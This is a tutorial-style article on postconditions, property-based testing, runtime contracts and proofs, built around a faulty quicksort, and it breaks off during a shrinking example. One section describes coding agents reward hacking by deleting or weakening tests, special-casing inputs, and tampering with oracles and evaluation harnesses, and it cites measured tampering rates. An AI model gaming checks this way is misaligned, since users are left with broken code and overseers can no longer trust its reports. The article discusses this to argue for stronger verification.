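# Property-Based Tests and Runtime Contracts as Executable Postconditions

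## Postconditions and the ways to check them

A postcondition is a statement that must be true of a function's result, given the input that produced it. For a square-root function, it might be that the result squared is within a small tolerance of the input. Computer scientists have used postconditions since the 1960s to specify what code should do, separately from how it does it. A computer can also evaluate many of them directly, and two techniques rely on this. Property-based testing runs a function on many random inputs and checks the postcondition for each one. Runtime contracts check it on the calls that a running program actually makes. Both techniques could also be used for a newer task, deciding whether to accept code written by an AI agent.

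### The form of a postcondition

The square-root function owes its caller nothing for an input of −1. A precondition is a statement about the input that the caller must make true before the call, here that the number is not negative. The inputs that satisfy the precondition make up the domain, the set D for which the postcondition is promised. The whole promise then has the form

> for every x in D, P(x, f(x))

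where f is the function, f(x) is its result and P is a condition that comes out true or false. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, spell out the precondition instead: for every x in X, pre(x) implies P(x, f(x)), where X is everything the function could receive. The two forms are equivalent. Outside D the function may return nonsense or crash, and the promise is still intact.

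P takes both x and f(x), so a postcondition relates the output to the input without describing how f computes it. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) defines a specification as a precondition and a postcondition that should not depend on any particular implementation. Two programs with completely different internals can therefore meet the same postcondition, and someone can write the postcondition before any code exists.

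Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. Here P is the precondition and R is the postcondition, written as P in the form above. Hoare's main example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y, and it covers every pair of numbers.

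Hoare's statement about his program covers only runs that finish. If y is 0, the program subtracts zero forever, and the statement remains true because no run ends with a wrong answer. Hoare noted that the notation does not guarantee termination. Later work often has a stronger requirement. In *Quicksort Revisited*, for example, Certezeanu, Drossopoulou and colleagues adopt total correctness, under which the program must also stop without crashing. The form with f(x) assumes total correctness because it refers to a result.

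### A quicksort that loses elements

Hoare also invented quicksort, in 1959, while working on machine translation from Russian and needing to put words in alphabetical order. The algorithm picks one element as the pivot, separates the smaller elements from the larger ones, sorts each group the same way and joins the pieces. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, illustrate property-based testing with a faulty version in Python, which looks roughly like this:

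```python
def quicksort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    pivot, rest = xs[0], xs[1:]
    smaller = [x for x in rest if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in rest if x > pivot]    # should be >=
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
```

The function correctly returns [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2]. For [2, 1, 2], the pivot is 2, and the other 2 is neither smaller nor larger than the pivot, so it goes into neither group and the function returns [1, 2]. It sorts every list without repeated elements correctly but drops the extra copies from all other lists.

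A sorting function has a postcondition in two parts. Write xs for the input and ys for the output:

- ys is in order: each element is less than or equal to the next.
- ys is a permutation of xs: every value occurs exactly as many times in ys as in xs.

Both parts are necessary. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies the ordering part, since an empty list has no elements out of place, and a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies the permutation part. The faulty quicksort always returns a list in order, so only the permutation part exposes it. Naziri and colleagues likewise observe that a quicksort that drops elements passes a test that checks only order. For integers, the two parts together allow exactly one output for each input, but many useful postconditions are much looser.

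The domain here is every finite list of integers, including the empty one. *Loop invariants* (2012), a survey of the conditions that programs preserve as they loop, specifies sorting with the same two-part postcondition but requires a non-empty array, and describes the restriction as a simplification that is easy to drop. Certezeanu and colleagues also exclude empty arrays. A sorting function that crashes only on empty arrays is correct under either of those preconditions but has a bug under the one used here.

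In Python the full postcondition takes a few lines, with the standard `Counter` tallying how often each value occurs:

```python
def is_sorted_copy(xs, ys):
    in_order = all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    same_elements = Counter(xs) == Counter(ys)
    return in_order and same_elements
```

### Four ways to check it

Every test needs a way to decide whether a result is acceptable, which testers call the oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that researchers had worked for decades on generating test inputs automatically but had done much less on judging the outputs. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to check each result. A postcondition that a computer can evaluate removes that work, because the same few lines of code can check the output for any input in the domain.

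The most common kind of test does without a general oracle. An example-based test fixes an input by hand and compares the result with an answer that its author worked out beforehand:

```python
assert quicksort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
```

The faulty quicksort passes, but an author who had thought of repeated elements and written [2, 1, 2] instead would have found the bug immediately. Whether such a test finds a bug therefore depends on which inputs its author thinks of. David MacIver, who wrote the Python testing library Hypothesis, discussed this weakness in *In praise of property-based testing* (Increment, 2019). His example is a test that, according to its name, checks that users can join a project up to its limit of collaborators. The test adds three users, all with email addresses at one domain, to a project with a limit of three. A failure would show that the general claim is false,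 but a pass shows little more than that three such users can join such a project.

A property-based test replaces the chosen input with a generator, code that draws inputs at random, and replaces the expected answer with a property, a true-or-false check that should hold for every input in the domain. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the language Haskell, and Hypothesis brought it to Python:

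```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_quicksort(xs):
    assert is_sorted_copy(xs, quicksort(xs))
```

The `@given` line makes Hypothesis draw lists of integers, 100 of them by default according to Naziri and colleagues. Once it draws a list with a repeated element, the test fails, and Hypothesis then searches for a simpler failing list, the simplest being [0, 0]. The test's author didn't have to think of duplicates, but did have to think of the permutation half of the property, because with the ordering half alone the test would pass however many lists Hypothesis drew.

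A runtime contract attaches the same condition to the function itself. With icontract, a Python library for this purpose, it takes one line above the definition:

```python
@icontract.ensure(lambda xs, result: is_sorted_copy(xs, result))
def quicksort(xs):
    ...
```

Each call to `quicksort` now checks the postcondition before returning, and a violation raises an error that includes the condition and the values involved. According to icontract's *Usage* page, the checks run on every call unless someone starts Python in optimized mode or disables a contract individually. The contract needs no generator, because the program's users supply the inputs. If they never sort a list with repeats, the bug goes undetected but does them no harm.

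A static proof, the last of the four, does not run the function. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the programmer writes the postcondition after the keyword `ensures`. A tutorial from Dafny (2023) describes how this works for selection sort, a related algorithm. The compiler turns the code and the postcondition into one mathematical formula, and an automated theorem prover tries to prove it. If the prover succeeds, the postcondition holds for every input in the domain. The tutorial first proves that the output is ordered, then adds the requirement that the array keep its values. A proof of ordering alone would be valid, but ordering could also be proved for the faulty quicksort.

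| Check | Inputs it covers | When it runs | What a pass means | On the faulty quicksort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example-based test | The one or few that the author chose | When someone runs the tests | The results were right for those inputs | Passes, unless an example contains a repeat |
| Property-based test | A random sample from the domain | When someone runs the tests | No drawn input was a counterexample | Fails when the generator draws a list with a repeat |
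| Runtime contract | The inputs of real calls | During each call | This call's result was right | Raises an error on the first real list with a repeat |
| Static proof | Every input in the domain | Before the program runs | The postcondition holds throughout the domain | No proof exists |

The last three rows assume the full two-part postcondition.

The methods in the table differ in what a pass or a failure establishes. When a test or contract fails on a valid input, the function has violated its postcondition on that input. A pass shows only that the postcondition held for the inputs that ran. A successful proof is conclusive, but a failed attempt leaves the question open, since the code may be correct and the prover may need help. Certezeanu and colleagues had to supply extra lemmas before Dafny could establish four of the eighteen intermediate assertions in their correct quicksort.

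*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) treats these methods as complements. One reason to agree is that the property-based test and the contract in the code above use the same function, `is_sorted_copy`. A team that already has the contract can get most of a property-based test by calling `quicksort` on random lists and checking whether any call raises an error.

None of the four can establish whether P was the right thing to ask for, because only the person who wanted the function can say what they meant. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from a list of integers. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader expects [1, 2, 3, 4], and another, who wants every repeated number gone, expects [1, 3, 4]. The faulty quicksort is a similar case. It returns the distinct elements of its input in ascending order, so it would be correct if the task were to sort the list and keep one copy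 of each element.

### Why it matters when an agent writes the code

A programmer who writes a sorting function by hand usually has the requirement in mind, and a colleague may read the result. Neither safeguard is reliable when the author is an agent, meaning a language model that runs commands and edits files to complete a task. Lahiri argues that people now accept generated code faster than anyone can review it, and that the code looks right whether or not it is. The bug in the example is a single missing character, and the function still gives correct answers on most of the lists a reviewer would try. Someone who delegates the work without planning to read every line needs a criterion that a machine can check, and a postcondition is a natural candidate.

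An agent can satisfy such a criterion while defeating its purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking, also called specification gaming, as an agent finding an effective but unintended way to obtain its reward. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where the reward is a number that training increases. For coding agents that number often comes from running tests, so *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) applies the term to output that passes the tests without solving the task. The paper argues more generally that any check we can build is a stand-in for what the user wants, and that training against a stand-in teaches a model to exploit the difference.

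Dharna and colleagues separate flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment around it, though they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. The distinction is fairly concrete for the sorting task. If the acceptance test checks only that the output is in order, an agent can pass by always returning an empty list, and the remedy is a stronger postcondition. If the test also checks that the output has the same elements as the input, but is in a folder the agent can write to, the agent can delete that second check, and improving the postcondition doesn't help. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists changing or deleting tests among the known forms of reward hacking, alongside code that special-cases the test inputs. Special-casing is easy for a fixed example such as `quicksort([3, 1, 2])` and much harder for lists generated when the test runs, which is one argument for property-based tests over fixed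 examples.

Agents can interfere with the checks themselves. The Qwen Team's automated review of one model's runs on software repair tasks flagged tampering with the tests' oracle in 3.69% of runs and with the evaluation harness, the scripts that run the tests and report the outcome, in 8.25%. Runs with oracle tampering passed about 47% of the time and runs with harness tampering about 41%, against 60% for the model overall. These lower pass rates do not show that tampering is harmless where nobody has secured the checks, because the team had already closed several loopholes before the measurement and the model may have tampered mostly on tasks where it was stuck anyway.

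All four kinds of check are text in a file, and a small edit to any one of them is enough for the faulty quicksort to pass it. An agent could delete the example with the repeated element, restrict the generator to lists without repeats, remove the line that attaches the contract, or drop the permutation clause from `ensures` and prove what remains.

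## What a property says and how strong it is

The faulty quicksort fails `is_sorted_copy` but passes a check of order alone. Both checks are properties, so we learn little from a program passing a property until we know which wrong programs would also pass it.

### What counts as a property

Any postcondition that a computer can evaluate can be used as a property. Some properties are not postconditions, because they call the function f more than once or combine it with another function. For example, if f sorts a list, then f(f(x)) = f(x), because sorting a sorted list changes nothing.

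An expected value specifies the output for only one input. A property covers the whole domain, but it may accept several outputs for the same input, which some tasks require. Smallbone (2011), in *Property-based testing for functional programs*, describes an experiment in which students wrote programs to solve puzzles such as SEND + MORE = MONEY, where each letter stands for a different digit and the sum must be correct. Some of these puzzles have more than one solution. A test with one stored answer would reject a correct program that found another solution, while a property can check any solution by substituting the digits and doing the addition.

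An invariant is a condition on data that every operation must preserve. In a binary search tree, all keys to the left of a node are smaller than the node's key, and all keys to the right are larger. "Inserting a key into a valid tree gives a valid tree" is a weak property. Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, points out that all properties of this type would pass if every operation returned the empty tree.

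A complete specification accepts every correct program and rejects every incorrect one. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) calls a postcondition full if it does this and partial if it also accepts some wrong outputs. For a function that finds the largest element of a non-empty list, the full postcondition is that the result is in the list and that no element exceeds it. Without the second condition, a function that returns the smallest element would pass. Partial properties are still useful, and several can be combined into a full one. For sorting, the two properties are that the output is in order and that it is a permutation of the input.

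### Stronger and weaker properties

Property P is stronger than property Q if every program that satisfies P also satisfies Q, but some program satisfies Q without satisfying P. MIT's course reading *Designing Specifications* (2022) defines the same relation with sets. P is stronger than Q when the set of programs that satisfy P is a strict subset of the set of programs that satisfy Q. Two properties are incomparable when neither set contains the other.

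The table shows whether four wrong programs satisfy several properties of a sorting function. The program that repeats the first element comes from *Choosing properties in practice, part 1*, a tutorial on F# for Fun and Profit in which an imaginary malicious developer tries to pass each test without sorting the list. "Fails" means that at least one list is a counterexample.

| Property | Always returns [] | Returns the input unchanged | Repeats the first element n times | Faulty quicksort |
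|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is ordered | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Same length as the input | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| Same set of values | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| Permutation of the input | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Ordered, same length | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Ordered, permutation | fails | fails | fails | fails |

Order and permutation are incomparable, since a function that always returns an empty list satisfies only order, and one that returns its input unchanged satisfies only permutation. Permutation is stronger than both "same length" and "same set of values". Requiring both P and Q leaves only the programs in S(P) ∩ S(Q), so adding a check can never let more programs through, but the combined checks may still accept wrong programs. For example, a function that returns [1, 2, 2] for [1, 1, 2] is wrong, even though its output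 is ordered and has the right length and the right set of values.

A property's strength depends on both the inputs it covers and what it checks. Under MIT's rule, a specification gets stronger if its precondition allows more inputs or its postcondition guarantees more about the result. "The output is a permutation, for lists without repeats" is therefore weaker than the same statement for all lists, and the faulty quicksort satisfies the weaker version.

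Two specifications are incomparable, meaning neither is stronger, when one accepts more inputs and the other guarantees more about the result. One of MIT's specifications for a search function requires that the value occur in the array and guarantees that the function returns its lowest index. Another accepts any array and guarantees some matching index, or −1 if there is none. The second accepts more inputs but doesn't guarantee the lowest index.

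### Six kinds of property

Many properties have the same shape and differ only in the functions they mention. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) calls such a shape a property skeleton. The skeleton is written once, and a programmer fills in its parameters to get a concrete test. The six skeletons below cover most of the properties people write. The code leaves out the `@given` line, and the generator draws the arguments of each test.

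The simplest is a condition on one result:

```python
def test_permutation(xs):
    assert Counter(quicksort(xs)) == Counter(xs)
```

This test catches the faulty quicksort, on [0, 0] for instance, and lets through a function that returns its input unsorted.

A round trip applies an operation and then its inverse, and checks that the original value comes back. Sorting has no inverse, because the original order is gone, but saving and loading data does. Suppose a file format stores each number as four bytes with the most significant byte first, and the programmer has used the opposite order in both directions:

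```python
def encode(n):
    return n.to_bytes(4, "little")    # the format requires "big"

def decode(data):
    return int.from_bytes(data, "little")

def test_round_trip(n):               # n from 0 to 2**32 - 1
    assert decode(encode(n)) == n
```

The test passes for every n, so no generator could make it fail. But any other program that follows the format will read the number 1 as 16,777,216.

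A round-trip test cannot detect an encoder error that the decoder reverses. Let E and D be the correct encoder and decoder, and let π be any reversible rearrangement of the bytes. If the programmer's encoder computes π(E(x)) and the decoder undoes π before applying D, the result is D(π⁻¹(π(E(x)))) = D(E(x)) = x. The test establishes only that the encoder loses no information and that the decoder reverses the encoding. It does catch an encoder that loses information, such as one that keeps only the two lowest bytes and so turns 65,536 into 0. To catch the wrong byte order, the test needs an expected output that is independent of the encoder and decoder. One hand-written example is enough: `encode(1)` must equal the four bytes 0, 0, 0, 1.

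A metamorphic relation compares two runs whose inputs differ in a known way. It is useful when the right answer is hard to recognize. Hughes's example is the shortest path through a graph. Checking that a path is the shortest is difficult, but a test can easily compare it with the paths from neighbouring nodes, since going through a neighbour must never be shorter. For sorting, F# for Fun and Profit negates every number, which should reverse the sorted order:

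```python
def test_negation(xs):
    negated = quicksort([-x for x in xs])
    assert negated == [-y for y in reversed(quicksort(xs))]
```

A function that returns its input unchanged fails on [1, 0]. The faulty quicksort passes because it drops the same repeats in both runs. Another relation is that sorting `xs + xs` should give a list twice as long as sorting `xs`. The faulty quicksort violates this on every non-empty list. Two metamorphic relations for the same function can therefore catch almost entirely different faults.

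A differential test compares the result with that of another implementation:

```python
def test_against_builtin(xs):
    assert quicksort(xs) == sorted(xs)
```

For integers this is a complete specification, as long as Python's `sorted` is correct, and it catches all four wrong programs in the table. It misses any fault that the two implementations share. For example, the test would pass if it compared `quicksort` with last year's version, which already had the `>`.

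The second implementation can be another function in the same program. Naziri and colleagues describe a test of the database PostgreSQL that computes one answer in two ways within the same query. `nth_value` picks the n-th value from a range of rows, while `array_agg` collects all the values in that range and the test takes the n-th. The two results differed, which exposed a bug in `nth_value`. The test would have missed the bug if the server had picked the same wrong rows for both functions, because the results would have matched.

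A test that compares results with a reference implementation can also be too strict. If the task is to sort customer records by surname and the specification doesn't say how to order two people called Smith, a correct function may order them differently from `sorted`, so the test can fail when there is no bug. Equality checks are poorly suited to specifications that allow several outputs for the same input, which MIT calls underdetermined.

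A model is a simpler stand-in for the data under test. For a search tree, an ordinary Python dictionary can play this role. Here `to_list` returns the tree's keys and values in key order:

```python
def test_insert(tree, k, v):
    model = dict(to_list(tree))
    model[k] = v
    assert to_list(insert(k, v, tree)) == sorted(model.items())
```

The test catches an `insert` that adds a second entry for a key already in the tree. It does not check the tree's shape, so an `insert` that strings all the nodes into one long chain passes, even if the requirement was a balanced tree with fast lookups.

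The last kind only runs the function:

```python
def test_no_crash(xs):
    quicksort(xs)
```

This property fails if the programmer forgets the empty list, because `xs[0]` then raises an error. Any function that always returns something passes, including the faulty quicksort. The property is the weakest of the six, because a function that satisfies any of the others for every input must also return a result for every input.

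### Which kinds caught Hughes's planted bugs

Hughes tested several of these kinds on the same code, a binary search tree with operations to create an empty tree, insert, delete and find keys, and merge two trees (`union`). He wrote eight faulty versions, three with a bug in `insert`, two with a bug in `delete` and three with a bug in `union`. One faulty `insert` threw away the existing tree, and one faulty `union` sometimes kept the wrong value when both trees had the same key.

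The properties that checked only whether the resulting tree was valid missed five of the eight bugs. At least one postcondition, one metamorphic property and one model-based property caught each bug. Model-based testing required only one property per operation, and each property found every bug in its operation. Hughes had to derive sixteen metamorphic properties, many of which missed bugs on their own.

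He also measured speed on seven of the bugs. For each property that could detect a bug, he had QuickCheck find a counterexample 1,000 times and recorded the mean number of random tests this took:

| Kind of property | Average | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 5.8 | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| Metamorphic | 56 | 2.4 | 714 |
| Postcondition | 77 | 7.1 | 245 |

QuickCheck runs 100 tests by default. If each test had the same chance of failing, a property that takes 714 tests on average to expose a bug would expose it in about 13% of default runs.

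Strength determines whether a counterexample exists, but part of this difference comes from how the check is written, which affects how soon the tool finds one. For one bug in `union`, the postcondition needed 50 tests on average and the model-based property needed 8.4, although the two are logically equivalent. The model-based property compares every key and value in the merged tree. The postcondition looks up only one random key, so it can miss the bug even when a test triggers it.

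Excluding awkward inputs can also weaken a property. Hughes first tried the metamorphic property that the order of two insertions doesn't matter. This is false when both insertions use the same key, because the later value replaces the earlier one. One repair is to require different keys, and another is to state what should happen when the keys are equal. The version that required different keys detected only one of the eight faulty programs, compared with three for the version that handled equal keys.

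All of these results come from one small data structure with an unusually convenient model, and Hughes chose the bugs himself. His modest advice is to use model-based properties with validity checks when time is short, and metamorphic properties when a model would take a lot of work to build or would resemble the code too closely.

### What Python programmers write

de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2026), in *Property-based testing in Python*, looked at what people write in practice. They found 7,612 property-based tests in 244 projects that use Hypothesis, drew 367 at random and sorted them into nine categories by hand. The table groups their categories under the kinds described above.

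| Kind | Categories in the study | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on one result | Some Things Never Change; Hard to Prove, Easy to Verify; Outputs Within Expected Bounds | 139 | 37.9% |
| Comparison with a trusted implementation | Test Oracle | 110 | 30.0% |
| Round trip | There and Back Again | 51 | 13.9% |
| Relation between runs | Different Paths, Same Destination; Idempotence | 24 | 6.5% |
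| Expected error on invalid input | Testing for Exceptions | 18 | 4.9% |
| Does not crash | Testing for Crashes | 16 | 4.4% |
| Other | Other | 9 | 2.5% |

Comparison with a trusted implementation is the largest single category in the study. Conditions on one result are more common only when their categories are combined, and many of them are weak. The study's example of "Some Things Never Change" checks that a conversion preserves the length of a list, so a function that replaced every element with zero would pass. Tests that only check for crashes are rare, as are metamorphic relations. The sample contains no test for idempotence, the property f(f(x)) = f(x), although it is a standard textbook example. Agents seem to write different kinds of tests. Naziri and colleagues found that 41% of the oracles one agent wrote compare the output with another run or another implementation.

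The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. Two of the study's authors classified the tests independently, and their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then resolved their differences in at least 20 hours of discussion. The 367 tests also come from only 108 of the 244 projects. In April 2026, Hypothesis released a much larger corpus, with 28,928 tests from 1,529 repositories.

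### Do properties avoid restating the implementation?

Hughes warns programmers not to replicate their code in their tests. A test that predicts the reverse of a random list needs a second reverse function, which takes as much work to write as the first and may be based on the same misconception. Properties are meant to solve this problem, but whether they do depends on several premises that do not always hold.

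Testing with a postcondition assumes that the test can check a result without computing it. This is true of sorting, and of splitting a string at its commas, where the test can join the pieces and compare them with the original. Looking up a key in a tree is harder, because a postcondition for `find` has to work out whether the key is present and with what value, which is the job of `find` itself. Hughes avoids this by constructing inputs with a known answer. After inserting key k with value v, `find` must return v. That covers every tree containing k only if an insertion can produce every such tree, so he adds a property to test that.

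The claim also assumes that the property remains strong enough to be useful. A popular property for list reversal is that reversing twice restores the list. A function that returns its input unchanged satisfies this property, though a single example test on `[1, 2, 3]` would have caught it. F# for Fun and Profit has a better property, which in Python is `rev(xs + [x]) == [x] + rev(xs)`. A function that reverses the list and then adds a 7 at the end still satisfies it. Adding the requirement `rev([]) == []` rules that function out and fixes the result for every list, by induction on its length. But these two equations are also a recursive program for reversing a list, so in this case the complete property restates an implementation, although not necessarily the one under test.

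A property can look different from the code it tests and still depend on it. The obvious way to check that `ys` is a permutation of `xs` is to sort both lists and compare them. If the test sorts them with the faulty quicksort, which drops repeated values, `quicksort(ys) == quicksort(xs)` is always true because both sides have lost the same repeats. Comparing the counts of each value with `Counter` avoids the problem.

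Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, found the same fault as in the byte-order example in the tests of an air traffic control simulator. One test checked the width of the oval that a waiting aircraft flies, with a tolerance of 6%. When Canedo changed a speed in the program from 230 to 200 knots, the turn radius shrank by 24%, but the test still passed because it calculated the expected width using the program's own turn-radius function at the same wrong speed. After Canedo based the expected value on the published flight procedure, the test suite caught eight more of 46 mutants, copies of the program with a small deliberate fault. These figures come from one simulator and one author.

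This risk is greatest when properties are taken from the code itself. Smallbone's tool QuickSpec runs functions on random inputs and reports equations that held every time. For a text-formatting library, it found 10 of the 11 laws the library's author had listed by hand. A tool like this applied to the faulty quicksort could report that `quicksort(xs + xs)` equals `quicksort(xs)`. A reader may notice the bug from this equation, but a test suite that includes it will reject the corrected version.

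Finally, the claim is too strict in treating restatement as something to avoid. De Oliveira and colleagues describe a test for the data library Polars that recomputes a timestamp in milliseconds with one line of integer arithmetic, using none of the library's code. Naziri and colleagues describe a much larger restatement, a 92-line Python model that an agent wrote from the manual page for cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. The agent compared the model's predictions with cronie's output. For a job that should run every second weekday starting on Sunday, cronie also listed a run on Monday. The model could expose this bug because the agent had based it on the manual. A misreading of the manual would have produced a false alarm, so someone still had to check whether the model or the program was right.

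## How QuickCheck and Hypothesis search for a counterexample

If a program is wrong and the property is complete, at least one input is a counterexample. A testing tool has to find one, usually in an infinite domain and within about a second. QuickCheck and Hypothesis both draw inputs at random and then simplify the first one that fails. They differ in how much control they give the programmer over the draws and in how they simplify the failing input.

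### The test loop

In Python, the procedure looks roughly like this:

```python
def find_counterexample(draw, valid, holds, max_runs=100):
    runs = 0
    while runs < max_runs:
        x = draw()
        if not valid(x):
            continue                # discard, not counted as a run
        runs += 1
        if not holds(x):
            return shrink(x, valid, holds)
    return None                     # the test passes

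def shrink(x, valid, holds):
    for y in simpler_versions(x):
        if valid(y) and not holds(y):
            return shrink(y, valid, holds)
    return x                        # no simpler version fails
```

Here `draw` is the generator, `valid` checks the precondition and `holds` is the property. *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (Keles, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes QuickCheck's procedure as two loops, one that generates inputs and checks them and one that shrinks inputs and checks them. A real tool also limits the number of discards, because the first loop would otherwise run forever if the generator never produced a valid input.

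Both libraries stop after 100 runs by default. Claessen and Hughes (2000) call this number "rather arbitrary", and QuickCheck gives up after 1,000 candidate inputs even if fewer than 100 were valid. According to its documentation, Hypothesis runs a test on integers from 0 to 19 only 20 times, because there are no other inputs to try, and calls the test function about 200 times if the test discards half its inputs. The documentation describes tens of thousands of runs as reasonable for a one-off test. In the algebra library SymPy, Hypothesis has found new bugs after several million runs.

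### Generators in QuickCheck

QuickCheck chooses a generator based on the type of the property's argument. If a property takes a list of integers, QuickCheck combines its generator for lists with its generator for integers. For a new type, the programmer builds a generator from existing ones with functions called combinators. `oneof` picks among several generators with equal probability, and `frequency` picks with weighted probability.

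The weights matter more than one might expect. Suppose a list generator repeatedly chooses between stopping and adding an element. With equal weights, the average list has one element. With weights of 1 for stopping and 4 for adding, it has four. Trees are worse, because each branch needs two more trees. If the generator picks a leaf with probability 1/3 and a branch with probability 2/3, the probability p that it ever finishes satisfies

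> p = 1/3 + (2/3)p²

The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the smaller one is the answer, so half of all draws never end.

Claessen and Hughes solve this with a size parameter, a number that every generator can read. Their tree generator halves the size for each subtree and produces a leaf when it reaches zero. QuickCheck starts with small sizes and raises them as the test proceeds. This makes the inputs more varied and the first counterexample more likely to be small. How fast the size grows can matter a lot. When Keles and colleagues tested balanced search trees with RackCheck, a library for the language Racket, the default sizes slowed the search considerably, and they switched to a size that grows with the logarithm of the number of tests.

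A conditional property has the form `condition ==> property`, and QuickCheck discards any input for which the condition is false. Claessen and Hughes use one to test a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. The result should be sorted, provided the original list was. The test passed 100 times, but this was less impressive than it sounds. QuickCheck has two functions for observing what it generated: `classify` counts the inputs in a category, and `collect` prints a histogram. In one run, `collect` gave these list lengths:

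| Length of the list | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 49 | 32 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Only 19 of the 100 tests inserted into a list with more than one element, because the condition accepts only sorted lists. Every list of length 0 or 1 is sorted, but most longer lists are not.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when they tested a unifier, a program that looks for values of the variables that make two expressions equal. Many of its properties apply only if such values exist. Every property passed, but in over 95% of the tests that met this condition, one of the expressions was just a variable, because two random expressions rarely match otherwise. They then wrote a generator that creates a pair by replacing different parts of a single expression with variables, which reduced the trivial cases to 20–25%.

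### Who should choose the distribution

Claessen and Hughes deliberately gave QuickCheck's users control over how often each kind of input appears. Hypothesis instead has users choose only the domain (which inputs are possible), and the library chooses the distribution. The reasons given in its documentation are that people tune distributions towards bugs they already suspect, and that a distribution that suits one property may be poor for another.

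The faulty quicksort supports Hypothesis's approach. It fails only on lists with a repeated element. If a generator drew five integers uniformly from all 64-bit values, the chance of a repeat would be less than one in 10¹⁸. With integers from −20 to 20, the range in the QuickCheck paper's first example, it would be about 22%. A programmer who had not thought of repeats would have no reason to prefer the second generator. Hypothesis sometimes copies one part of an input over another because some bugs need two equal values. It also favours the endpoints of ranges and tries constants found in the source code.

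The unifier example supports the opposite view, because a general-purpose library has no information about which expressions are likely to match. But the problem there was solved by building the pairs in a better way, which Hypothesis also allows. Hypothesis only prevents users from setting the weights directly, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

### Three ways to generate a sorted list

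Suppose we want to test `insert(x, xs)`, which puts a number into a sorted list. The simplest approach is to draw any list and discard the unsorted ones with `assume()`:

```python
@given(st.integers(), st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_insert(x, xs):
    assume(xs == sorted(xs))
    assert is_sorted_copy([x] + xs, insert(x, xs))
```

If a list has n distinct elements and the generator draws each one independently in the same way, all n! orders are equally likely and exactly one is sorted. The filter therefore rejects a fraction 1 − 1/n! of these lists:

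| Distinct elements | Possible orders | Share rejected | Average draws per valid list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 83.3% | 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 99.2% | 120 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 99.99997% | 3,628,800 |

For length 5, the filter rejects 119 of every 120 lists, so 100 valid tests take about 12,000 draws. QuickCheck's limit of 1,000 candidates would yield about eight valid tests. The filter rejects a smaller share of lists with repeated elements, because they have fewer distinct orders.

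Filtering also skews the test toward short lists. If a generator drew lengths 0 to 5 equally often, about 74% of the lists that passed the filter would have at most one element, and only 1 in 326 would have five. QuickCheck's histogram shows the same pattern, with at most one element in 81 of 100 lists.

The second way is to draw any list and transform it into a valid one:

```python
sorted_lists = st.lists(st.integers()).map(sorted)
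```

Sorting each generated list discards nothing and keeps the original distribution of lengths. This approach works when a function turns every input into a valid one and can still produce every valid input. `sorted(set(xs))` always returns a sorted list, but it can't produce one with repeated elements.

The third way is to build the list so that it cannot be out of order. This generator draws a starting value and a list of gaps, none of them negative, and adds them up:

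```python
@st.composite
def sorted_lists(draw):
    value = draw(st.integers())
    xs = []
    for gap in draw(st.lists(st.integers(min_value=0))):
        value += gap
        xs.append(value)
    return xs
```

It can produce every sorted list of integers, including the empty list and lists with repeats (a gap of 0). For sorted lists this is more work than `.map(sorted)`, but many structures have no equivalent of `sorted`. For example, no standard function turns an arbitrary tree into a valid program. The extra code can also be wrong. Claessen and Hughes found that their errors were split about evenly among generators, specifications and the programs under test.

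Filters are still reasonable for rare exceptions, such as a divisor of zero. The Hypothesis documentation recommends `.filter()` over `assume()` where possible. With `.filter()`, Hypothesis redraws a rejected value several times before abandoning the whole input, and it can sometimes rewrite a simple condition so that no retries are needed. If a test rejects too many inputs, Hypothesis raises a health-check error, which a programmer or an agent can suppress.

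No health check catches a test that returns early:

```python
if xs != sorted(xs):
    return
```

Hypothesis counts each early return as a pass. If all the lists had five distinct elements, a default run of 100 examples would check the postcondition on an average of fewer than one list. About 43% of such runs would never check it, and those would pass whatever `insert` did.

### Shrinking a counterexample by hand

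Random counterexamples tend to contain a lot that has nothing to do with the bug. Suppose the test of the faulty quicksort fails on [7, −4, 12, −4], for which the function returns [−4, 7, 12]. The second loop tries simpler lists and keeps each one that still fails:

| Change | List | Result of `quicksort` | Property | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 7 | [−4, 12, −4] | [−4, 12] | fails | keep |
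| Delete the first −4 | [12, −4] | [−4, 12] | holds | undo |
| Delete 12 | [−4, −4] | [−4] | fails | keep |
| Delete one −4 | [−4] | [−4] | holds | undo |
| Replace the first −4 with 0 | [0, −4] | [−4, 0] | holds | undo |
| Replace both with 0 | [0, 0] | [0] | fails | keep |

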